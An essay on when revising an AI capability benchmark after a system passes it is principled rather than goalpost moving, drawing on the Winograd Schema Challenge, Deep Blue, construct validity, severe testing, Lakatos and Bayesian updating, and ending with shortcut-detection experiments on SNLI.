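# When revising a capability test after it is passed is principled rather than goalpost moving

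## What it means to revise a test after it is passed

A capability test, usually called a "benchmark" in artificial intelligence, is a set of tasks whose score researchers take as evidence that a system has some ability. Many benchmarks go through the same sequence. Somebody publishes a test and explains why a machine would need a certain ability to pass it. When a machine passes, critics say that the test was flawed, and they change it, replace it or decide that a pass means less than people had thought. Admirers of the machine answer that the critics are moving the goalposts. Sometimes the critics have found a real fault and sometimes they are protecting an opinion they already held, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

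The Winograd Schema Challenge went through the whole sequence in about twelve years. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. A program sees one sentence of each pair, picked at random, so guessing scores about 50%, while people score around 95%. Levesque and his collaborators thought that a machine would need common sense to do well, such as knowledge of containers and sizes in this example. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences.

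Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) later concluded, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, that the challenge had been a poor test because solving its schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Ernest Davis had written most of the schemas, and Vid Kocijan had built the first system to do much better than chance on them. Their roles in making and beating the test don't make them right, but it is hard to attribute their conclusion to resentment that the test was beaten.

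### The vocabulary

A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure, as distinct from the score. In the Winograd case, the construct is common sense and the score is the percentage of pronouns resolved correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving the problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key. If a model could reach the answers without multi-step reasoning, the test would have low construct validity, no matter how carefully someone had checked the key.

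A shortcut is a feature of the test that lets a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In one Winograd sentence, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Because people talk about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees, a system can choose the roof by word association alone.

A test is contaminated when the training data contains its items, their answers or close variants. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in a training dataset for the open model Olmo 3. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error. A near-duplicate is a training example that differs from a test item only in ways that do not change the answer. For example, one programming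 exercise in the benchmark MBPP asks for a function that turns lists within lists into a single plain list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a differently written function for the same job in Olmo's training data.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer tell them apart. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* gives CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday facts, as an example of a test that language models have saturated.

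### Six kinds of revision

A revision is any change that someone makes, after a pass, to a test's items, scoring, running conditions or interpretation, or a decision to retire the test. Goalpost moving is a revision that someone makes to avoid a conclusion, without a fault in the test that would justify it. Revisions come in six kinds:

1. Correcting the answer key or the grader. If a grader marks "0.5" wrong because the key has "1/2", the grader needs repair.
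2. Replacing leaked items. Davis wrote 60 further Winograd schemas in 2015 and kept them unpublished, so a tester could swap them in for the public ones.
3. Adding harder items of the same sort. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on François Chollet's puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and a harder second version followed in early 2025.
4. Changing the running conditions, such as the tools a system may use, the number of attempts it gets or the practice it may have beforehand.
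5. Changing the construct. The third version of ARC-AGI, from March 2026, is interactive and targets exploration, goal-setting and planning.
6. Retiring the test.

The original claim combines a rule (a system that passes this test has common sense) with a verdict (this system passed, so it has common sense). Correcting the answer key or replacing leaked items doesn't change the rule. The verdict may change, since the system has to take the test again, but the same rule that everyone had accepted still applies.

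A pass may also survive the revision. In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word association solves 37 of the 273 standard Winograd sentences. That is a real fault, and removing those sentences is a proper revision. But even if the system that scored 90.1% had got all 37 right, it would still have about 209 of the remaining 236, or 89%. To overturn the pass, critics needed a bigger fault. Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed several: lax scoring, further patterns in the sentences that give the answer away, and knowledge leaking in from huge training sets. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly.

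Adding harder items is compatible with the rule if they are meant to separate systems that all score near the maximum. A school can add a harder mathematics paper without taking back anyone's pass in the easier one. The reviser breaks the rule by saying that only the harder paper shows real mathematical ability. The new items can be the same in both cases, so one has to read what the reviser says about the old version.

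Changing a test's running conditions usually narrows the rule for inferring a capability from a pass. The Winograd systems of 2019 had trained on problems of the same kind, and Kocijan and colleagues wrote that there was no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas, because the challenge was meant for programs that had already learned to resolve pronouns in general. If everybody understood this from the start, barring such training only enforces the original rule. If nobody had said it, the rule has narrowed to "a system that passes without practice has common sense", and whoever narrowed it needs to explain why practice should matter.

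Changing the construct a test measures doesn't logically affect the old rule, because the new test is about something else. Yet people often present the new test as if it cancelled the old result. After models passed the Winograd test, researchers built versions that also ask for an explanation, and models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. But human readers resolve such pronouns automatically, usually without noticing any ambiguity, and putting the reasons into words is arguably a further ability. However, Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that the test ask for explanations, long before any machine did well, so it would be unfair to call the idea a reaction to the pass.

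Retiring a test does not by itself settle whether passing it shows the capability. Researchers can retire a saturated test because it no longer distinguishes between systems, while still accepting that a pass shows the capability. If they retire a test because it is invalid, they also reject that inference.

### The test, the claim and the definition

Changes to a test leave a public trace, such as new items, a new scoring script, or a new version number. But people can also change what they conclude from a test, or how they define the ability it is meant to measure, without changing the test itself, and they have done both with chess.

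In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* contrasts this often-quoted passage with IBM's Deep Blue, which produced moves of extraordinary quality but could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times story, quotes Hofstadter's response: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

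The test had not changed, and nothing in that remark suggests that Hofstadter's idea of thought had changed either. He gave up the belief that passing the test requires thought. Gelernter reasoned the same way in *How Hard Is Chess*, written during the 1997 rematch, and used arithmetic as his precedent. People need a mind to add, he argued, but calculators add too, so adding does not require a mind.

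It is harder to show that anyone changed their definition of intelligence. The philosopher John Searle told the same New York Times reporter that human intelligence requires consciousness, which would rule out Deep Blue whatever it won. His definition may be wrong, but he did not invent it to exclude Deep Blue, because he had already written a book arguing against the possibility of mechanical thought. Hofstadter comes closer to having changed his definition. His book had grouped chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but by 1996 he ranked it below arts that, in his view, need a soul.

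Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent but thought most people had the wrong reason for saying so. The good reason, according to *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), is that the machine's abilities were narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or chat about the game it had just won. The bad reason is that it searched through positions "blindly". McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the steps in a grandmaster's brain would look just as blind if we could see them. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison the year before to argue the opposite, that a machine can play chess without deep thinking just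 as an airplane can fly without flapping. They disagree about whether playing chess well is itself thinking or whether thinking is only one way to do it, and no chess result could settle that.

### The "AI effect"

By then people had been complaining about this pattern for decades. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. The pattern is now called the "AI effect". AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 Stanford report that Brooks co-wrote, describes a gentler version, in which people get used to a technology and stop calling it AI.

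The best-known formulation comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler and is usually misquoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In his *CV*, Tesler gives his wording, from around 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was describing people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who must therefore call whatever a machine or an animal turns out to do something other than intelligence.

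The popular version of Tesler's saying is about the name of a research field. In *Quote*, O'Toole (2024), who traced the history of such sayings, gives the example of symbolic mathematics, which left AI and became a branch of algorithm design once programs could do it well. This could happen without anyone changing their mind about what those programs can do. In his own version, Tesler accuses people of redefining an ability to keep it for themselves, and only that kind of redefinition is goalpost moving.

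The AI effect can also be read charitably. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes it as what happens when someone solves a task without full-fledged intelligence, and on that account the critics have learned something about the task. A list of sayings can't establish whether people in fact hold machines to a harsher standard, which has to be tested with psychological experiments.

Another difficulty is that McCorduck's chorus has many members. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, recounts that Alan Turing was at first content with chess as a testbed for machine intelligence. In 1949 his critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi raised objections, and they found chess unimpressive because it is bound by rules. Anyone who sided with them could deny in 1997 that Deep Blue was intelligent without moving the goalposts. The charge holds only if the same person, or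 at least people making the same argument, treated a pass as sufficient beforehand and insufficient afterwards. Hofstadter did this with chess, and said so openly. He did not do it with the Winograd challenge, since he wrote to Davis in February 2011, eight years before it was passed, that clever engineers would find tricks to solve it with no understanding at all.

### The opposite worry

People can also be too ready to see intelligence in a simple program. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a scripted chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, and Gonçalves calls the AI effect its "conceptual dual." The modern form of the mistake is to infer an ability from a score. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, compare it to a puzzle website that tells its players they are smarter than 95% of CEOs because they finished a sudoku quickly.

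A test's label is weak evidence of what the test measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests measured separate things, we would expect two reasoning tests to rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often the mixed pairs agreed just as much. This doesn't prove that the tests measure one thing, because good models may tend to be good at everything. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, provides stronger evidence. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did, so high BBQ accuracy may reflect reasoning skill rather than fairness.

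Leaving a passed test unchanged is therefore not neutral. But a critic who looks for a flaw will nearly always find one. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and almost all had some weakness in their definitions, tasks, metrics or claims. A flaw found after a pass is therefore a weak reason to revise the test until someone shows that the flaw could have produced the pass.

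Some test flaws lower scores. In the same review, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for structured data, and a model that handles the format badly can look incapable of the task itself. Relaxing the format would then raise the score and improve the test. Such small changes are routine. Desai and colleagues added instructions such as "Respond only with a number" so that the grader could read more of the answers. Bean and colleagues also suggest allowing retries, to distinguish formatting problems from problems with the task. Retries are harmless after an unreadable answer, but if they are allowed after any wrong answer, a program that guesses at two-option questions like Levesque's will score 100%.

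## Theoretical arguments for and against a revision

A critic who dismisses a pass usually accepts the score but rejects the inference from the score to the ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this inference as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. In the Winograd case, M is the 90.1% of pronouns resolved and I is the claim that the system has common sense. A includes at least three assumptions: that the sentences contain no giveaway clues, that the system had not seen them in training, and that resolving such pronouns takes common sense. Anyone who accepts M and denies I has to deny something in A, so a critic should say which assumption failed.

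Four bodies of theory help in judging whether a revision is principled: psychologists' work on construct validity, Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests, Imre Lakatos's account of how people rescue a claim from counterexamples, and Bayesian probability.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem in the 1950s with personality tests. Nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a questionnaire score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) therefore proposed checking a test against everything a theory predicts about the trait. Scores on a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with sweaty palms after bad exam news and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but have little to do with social class. They called the set of laws linking a trait to other traits and to behaviour a "nomological network", and held that a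 construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

When a prediction from the network fails, they allow three explanations. The test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or somebody may have run the study badly. A surprising pass leaves a sceptic with the same choice. Suppose someone believes that no present program has common sense, and then a program passes a test of it. The score alone doesn't show whether the test is bad, the belief is false, or the test was run badly, for example with a leaked answer key.

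So a sceptic may blame the test, but needs new evidence to do so. Cronbach and Meehl require new data for any rescoring or new interpretation of an old test, just as they would for a new test, and they require the same of anyone who changes the theory instead. Otherwise people could tailor the change to the results they already have. A critic who tried one scoring rule after another on the Winograd answers, and stopped when the machines fell below the human level, would have shown only that some scoring rule puts them there.

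Their remarks on coaching help explain why practice should matter, a question the Winograd case left open. If coaching raises pupils' scores and also improves how they think in school, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test measures it poorly. For a program trained on pronoun problems, the equivalent check is whether the training also helped on other tasks that take common sense. Until someone has checked, it is too early to say that the practice spoiled the test.

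Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two kinds of fault in tests. A test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure ("construct underrepresentation"), or its scores can depend on something outside the construct ("construct-irrelevant variance"). This second fault can make a test too hard, as when difficult prose in a science exam stops poor readers from showing what they know. It can also make a test too easy, either because the wording gives answers away or because the material is already familiar, as when a sight-reading exam uses a piece the musician has practised. AI researchers call the first of these causes shortcuts and the second contamination.

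Omissions and extras justify different revisions. If something extra made the test easy, the system may have passed because of it, and the critic can suspend the old conclusion until the system has taken a version without it. If the test left something out, passing still shows that the system can do what the test covered. A driving test with no motorway section is incomplete, but it still shows that the people who passed can park. Critics who say that resolving pronouns is only one part of common sense are pointing out an omission, which is no reason to doubt that the machine can resolve pronouns.

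Messick thought that every assessment has both faults to some degree. He also admitted that people disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. For example, the American mathematics teachers' standards of 1989 made skill in communicating mathematical ideas part of "mathematical power", though it can seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. Similarly, in AI, one critic regards remembered facts as a contaminant in a test of reasoning, while another thinks most reasoning works by drawing on them.

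Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied this way of thinking to AI tests with very broad aims. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds oddly specific rooms, including one for carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a bundle of language tasks. The makers of these benchmarks chose readily available tasks without a theory of vision or language to guide them. People then read the scores as progress toward vision or language understanding in general, a reading that Raji and colleagues argue no such dataset could support.

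I think of this as a good argument for shrinking the claim and a poor one for building a harder test.

If no dataset can show general understanding of language, a benchmark's harder successor can't either, and failing the successor doesn't show that a machine lacks it. Some critics apply the argument selectively, using it to dismiss a pass on one general benchmark and then treating failure on the next as decisive.

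When the definition of an ability such as reasoning is unsettled, a critic can easily adopt a narrower one after a system passes the test, without contradicting anything on record. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues recommend that people who build on an older benchmark document their changes, explain how these improve validity, and report scores on both versions. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they add that contamination has probably raised the scores and ask for more care when people extend claims about "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

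Running both versions is useful, but if they disagree, the old one is not necessarily wrong. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of the same trait disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the trait. The test format can also cause disagreement. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes ranked models more alike than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. A revision that replaces multiple choice with free answers may therefore reorder the models for reasons unrelated to the ability.

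### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and there is a high probability that it would not have passed so well if it were false. For a capability test, the hypothesis is that the system has the ability, and severity is the probability that a system without the ability would have failed. If 5% of systems without the ability would pass, the severity is 0.95, but if a shortcut lets 60% of them pass, it drops to 0.40. The same answers are then much weaker evidence that the system has the ability.

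Severity measures how well somebody has tested a claim, and a badly tested claim may still be true. A critic who shows that a test was too lenient can therefore conclude only that the capability remains untested. To conclude that the system lacks the capability, the critic must show that it fails a test that a capable system would probably have passed.

Mayo also explains that people overrate passes because they compare the hypothesis they like with a weak rival. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite factor. But it hardly tests the 90% figure, since the true proportion could be almost anything above zero. Similarly, a score of 90.1% on the Winograd sentences rules out random guessing, but it doesn't establish common sense while word association remains a possible explanation.

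Critics can abuse this point, because there is always another rival explanation. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who observed that any hypothesis has a competitor that fits the data perfectly, namely that things just had to turn out as they did. In arguments about AI, "It must have found some trick" works the same way, because no result could count against it as long as nobody describes the trick. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) contains the rule that people do not take evidence seriously if they have decided beforehand to find a way to make it agree with their hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. This rule applies equally to a company that would have announced success at any score and to a critic who holds that machines can't understand language and would have explained away any pass.

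Critics mostly find flaws in a test after a machine has passed it, and the machine's admirers find the timing suspicious. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argued that timing matters only so far as it affects severity. After the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, for example, nineteen callers claimed responsibility, all of them after the first news reports. Nobody gave them much credence, since anyone could have made such a call, guilty or not. Investigators also worked backwards from facts they already knew, including an identification number on a piece of the van's chassis, to identify the man who had rented it. Their conclusion was better supported because the number would hardly have led to that rental if the bomb had been in another van.

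A flaw discovered after a test is passed can be as well established as one predicted beforehand. Searching widely for flaws weakens a critic's case more than searching late. Suppose a critic checks 20 surface features of the questions, such as sentence length or the order of the nouns, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to predict the answers by coincidence. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the test is clean. The critic can correct for this by checking the suspect feature on questions that weren't part of the search, which would meet Cronbach and Meehl's demand for fresh data.

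### Monster-barring and progressive revisions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how people save a claim from a counterexample. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, or solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil proposes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, giving 4. Another pupil calls this a monster, not a genuine polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. Lakatos called the move "monster-barring". It saves the formula without explaining why it failed, and the definition has to change again when someone finds another counterexample.

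Someone who responds to each machine success by saying that "real" reasoning is something else is also barring monsters. Other pupils in the dialogue do better by going back to the proof, which assumes that after removing one face of the solid you can stretch the rest out flat. You can't do this with the hollow cube. The pupils write the assumption into the theorem, which makes the theorem narrower and gives a reason for its limits. A critic of a capability test can do the same by finding the assumption in A that turned out false and stating it openly.

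Lakatos later developed a theory of scientific change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. Under this theory, scientists may protect a theory from an awkward result by changing the assumptions around it. But *Science as Successful Prediction* requires the new version to lead to the discovery of novel facts, so it has to predict more than its predecessor did, and some of the extra predictions have to come true. A series of changes is progressive if it meets this condition and degenerating if it only absorbs awkward results.

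*Summits and Goalposts* uses two episodes from astronomy to apply the distinction to AI. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding circles to their model of the planets' motions, which accounted for the known data but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. The essay argues that critics of AI should likewise offer a positive account of the ability and build an instrument to test it, as Chollet has done with the ARC-AGI series.

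It is easy to predict that today's machines will fail a harder test, and their failure would not show whether the old pass was genuine. Galle's discovery of Neptune was impressive because the planet also explained the known irregularities in Uranus's orbit. A critic's prediction should be tied to the old result in the same way. If word association produced the Winograd passes, systems should do badly on sentences where the associations point to the wrong noun, and keep doing well when the sentences are scrambled but the associated words remain. A system with common sense would show roughly the opposite pattern, so the critic's prediction could turn out to be wrong.

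Lakatos's distinction also works better on a series of revisions than on a single one. A single revision with no new prediction may just be unfinished work. Five such revisions in a row, each made shortly after a system passed the test, are harder to excuse, provided the same people made all five.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian probability can show how much a newly discovered flaw should change someone's mind, if they first estimate a few probabilities. The figures below are invented.

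Suppose a judge starts with a probability of 0.10 that a system has some ability. A system with the ability passes the test with probability 0.90, and a system without it passes with probability 0.05. Now imagine 1,000 such systems. About 100 have the ability, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 lack it, and 45 of those pass. So 90 of the 135 passing systems have the ability, and after a pass the judge's probability should rise to 0.67. In general, if the starting probability (the "prior") is p, and capable and incapable systems pass with probabilities c and i, the probability after a pass is

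pc / (pc + (1 − p)i).

Suppose a shortcut is then discovered that lets incapable systems pass with probability 0.60. Now 540 of the 900 incapable systems would pass, along with the same 90 capable ones, so the probability that a passing system is capable is 90/630, or about 0.14. The judge should give up most of the confidence gained from the pass. But 0.14 is still slightly above the prior of 0.10, because the discovery weakens the evidence for the ability without adding any evidence against it. A critic who concludes that the system lacks the ability because the test had a shortcut is relying only on the prior.

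To learn more, the judge needs a repaired test. Suppose capable systems pass it with probability 0.85 and incapable ones with probability 0.05. If the judge starts with a 0.14 probability that the system is capable, a pass raises it to 0.74 and a failure lowers it to 0.03. Failing this test is evidence that the system lacks the capability, because a capable system would probably have passed.

By contrast, a hard but badly made test might have questions so obscure that even capable systems pass only 30% of the time, while incapable ones pass 5% of the time. A failure on this test lowers the judge's probability that the system is capable only from 0.14 to 0.11. A critic who replaces a passed test with one that nearly every system fails, and then reports the failure, therefore adds very little evidence.

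The calculation with two tests assumes that their results are independent once we fix whether the system has the ability. This is false if the repaired test keeps part of the old shortcut, because an incapable system that passed the first test would then be more likely to pass the second. If its chance of passing again were 0.50 rather than 0.05, the judge's probability that the system has the ability would be only 0.22 after it passed the repaired test, instead of 0.74. The example also treats the ability as all or nothing, although most abilities come in degrees.

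The same evidence leaves people with different priors in different places:

| Evidence | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the original test, no known fault | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Same pass, after someone finds the shortcut | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Then passed the repaired test | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Or failed the repaired test | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Or failed the badly made hard test | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

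After the shortcut comes to light, the person who started at 0.50 still thinks the system probably has the ability, and the person who started at 0.01 thinks it almost certainly doesn't. Neither has made a mistake or acted in bad faith. A pass on the repaired test leaves the sceptic at 0.20, which is a large increase from 0.01, though an optimist may see it as stubbornness. It would be fair to accuse the sceptic of moving the goalposts if they had refused to update at all, or had changed the pass rates after seeing the result.

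People with different priors can still agree about the test. A pass on the original test multiplies everybody's odds that the machine has the capability by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05). With the shortcut the factor is only 1.5, and for the repaired test it is 17. These factors don't depend on the prior, so people can debate them and collect evidence about them without first agreeing about the machine.

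Often a critic only suspects a shortcut. If the judge with the 0.10 prior thinks there is an even chance that the shortcut exists, incapable systems pass with an average probability of 0.325, and a pass raises the judge's probability that the system has the ability to 0.24. Suspicion alone therefore justifies considerable caution. Someone who thought the ability unlikely also has more reason than others to suspect the test after a pass, which is one defence of examining unwelcome results more closely.

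Pass rates are hard to interpret. *Position* (2025) argues for treating benchmark evaluation as an inference with explicit assumptions about what a capability is. Many of these assumptions come from testing people and fit AI systems badly, because small changes to a question can change a system's answer even when they are not meant to trick it. A capable system may therefore be much less likely to pass than a capable person.

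Mayo's deeper objection is to Bayes factor tests, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The result is the same whether a researcher chose the rival hypothesis beforehand or constructed it to fit the data. Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, whom Mayo is answering, accept that on the Bayesian view the evidence stays the same however severe the test was. In the example, a critic who hunted for a shortcut until one fitted the answers may have set the 0.60 far too high, and the arithmetic would not reveal the error. One can still judge a revision without settling this dispute, because both sides can ask the critic to estimate the number again on fresh questions.

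### Six conditions

Together these arguments suggest six conditions for a principled revision.

1. The critic names a specific fault, and someone who doesn't know which systems passed can check it. An unnamed trick is compatible with every result. Keeping the checker ignorant of the results also prevents a search for faults only in the questions that an unwelcome winner got right.
2. The critic applies the same objection to every system, to people, and to failures. If remembering similar problems spoils a machine's pass, it spoils a student's as well. If a question is too ambiguous for a right answer to count, a wrong answer shouldn't count either. Equal treatment doesn't always give equal results. With the shortcut in place, a failure still lowers the judge's probability from 0.10 to about 0.03, because incapable systems fail more often than capable ones.
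3. The critic keeps the construct or announces the change. Cronbach and Meehl regard a change in the theory around a construct as a redefinition of it, and other people can't check a claim about "reasoning" if the word has quietly changed its meaning.
4. The critic states a passing mark before the next attempt. Without one, the critic can decide after every result that it wasn't enough.
5. The critic makes a prediction that could fail, and tests it on new data. The prediction has to follow from the alleged fault. "Machines will find this harder" follows from almost any theory.
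6. The critic gives credit for what the old pass did show. A test with an omission still shows what it covered, and a test with a shortcut may still provide a little evidence. Small amounts add up. Three passes on tests with unrelated shortcuts, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise a prior of 0.10 to 0.27.

A critic must meet more of these conditions to justify a stronger conclusion. Naming a checkable fault and applying it evenly is enough to justify suspending judgment about an old pass. Concluding that the system lacks the ability also requires a new test with a known passing mark and a result that could have gone the other way.

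### Two objections to the conditions

The conditions may seem too strict about changes to the construct, because people often can't say what an ability involves until something nearly has it. *Summits and Goalposts* compares such near misses to a contrast dye, which makes hidden structures visible in a medical scan. In its example, from a seminar on friendship with chatbots, a student who had made friends online realised that those friendships carried an unspoken assumption that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other. Nobody can assume this about a chatbot, and the student had not noticed that it mattered until they thought about chatbots.

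Discoveries of this kind are legitimate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one in psychology, in which an investigator finds that verbal and arithmetical subtests all correlate and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The investigator has to reconsider that conclusion when a puzzle with coloured blocks and mimed instructions turns out to correlate with them too. The third condition allows for such discoveries, since it requires only that critics announce a change of construct. The fourth must allow for them too, and since nobody could have stated a passing mark for a criterion that nobody had noticed, "in advance" can only mean before the next attempt.

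The second condition helps separate a discovery from an excuse. If a criterion was part of the concept all along, it should show up in how people judge each other. The student's example fits this fairly well, because people would feel hurt if an online friend came to town and didn't call. But two pen pals may never be able to meet, because one is in prison or too ill to travel, and most of us would still call them friends. Perhaps friendship requires only that they would meet if they could. That is a different criterion, and whoever proposes it should say whether a chatbot could satisfy it.

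The other objection is that the conditions let critics demand too much. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, holds that a benchmark fails if a system can satisfy it without the "target mechanism", the process the ability is supposed to consist in. On this view, learning a task in as few trials as a person does not show that a machine learns as a person does, because the number of trials measures only the outcome. Read literally, the rule makes any ordinary test impossible to pass, because a large enough table of stored answers could reproduce any finite set of correct responses without the mechanism. A critic could name this fault in every test, apply it to every machine, and never have to accept a pass.

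Severity is a more reasonable standard, because it requires only that a system without the ability would probably fail. In the worked example, incapable systems pass the good test 5% of the time, and a pass is still strong evidence. A demand for a mechanism also has to match the original claim. If the claim was that a machine learns by correcting itself from live feedback, it is fair to cut off the feedback and see whether the learning stops, and Kalaitzidis proposes such tests. If the claim was only that the machine can resolve pronouns, demanding a particular mechanism changes the construct, and the critic has to announce the change. The same demand would apply to people, whom we ordinarily credit with abilities without knowing the mechanism.

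Kalaitzidis accepts that the framework should be abandoned if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests built around mechanisms do. The proposal therefore makes a prediction that could fail, which meets the fifth condition. A critic who borrows only the slogan does not meet that condition, and could even satisfy the fourth by announcing a passing mark that nothing could reach. The fourth condition should therefore also require that a system with the ability would probably reach the mark, and that the critic can say what such a system would do to reach it.

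## Experiments that take the shortcut away

The Bayesian calculation assumed that 60% of incapable systems could pass by using the shortcut. That number was invented, but experimenters can often get evidence about it, using two main designs.

One experiment uses a partial-input baseline, a system that gets only part of each question. The experimenter deletes the part of each item that is needed to answer it legitimately, then trains or runs a system on the rest. If the system still scores well above chance, what remains must contain clues to some of the answers.

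The other design alters the test items. The experimenter finds a feature that predicts the right answers, such as a word that appears mostly in correct options, and rewrites each item so that the task stays the same but the feature predicts nothing or predicts the wrong answer. The system that passed the original test then takes the altered one. Its score should fall towards chance if it relied on the feature, and hardly change if it has the ability. Putting new names and numbers into an arithmetic problem is a mild version of this.

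A partial-input baseline can show that a test has a shortcut, but showing that a particular system used it requires altered items or something similar. Critics who have only a baseline often argue as if they had shown both.

### Half of a sentence pair

The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus tests whether a system can tell what follows from a sentence. Each item pairs a premise, taken from a photo caption, with a hypothesis, and the system has to say whether the hypothesis is definitely true, might be true, or is definitely false given the premise. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one of each kind. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the possible one is that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the false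 one is that she is not taking money for them.

Without the premise, nobody should do much better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, whereas always giving the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied texts, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

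The clues came from the workers' habits. Many wrote false hypotheses by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote hypotheses that might be true by adding a purpose. The workers picked up some habits from the instructions, where the official example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of a true hypothesis.

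Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into Easy items, which the blind classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the Easy items, 72.7% on the Hard ones and 86.5% overall. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues and that people had overestimated the models' success.

The full model's 72.7% on the Hard items is a better score than it looks. These are the items on which the clues misled the classifier, so a system that followed only those clues would have scored close to zero. The full model must have used something else, most likely the premise. The shortcut is therefore a reason to discount the 86.5%, but it is weak evidence that the model could not do the task at all.

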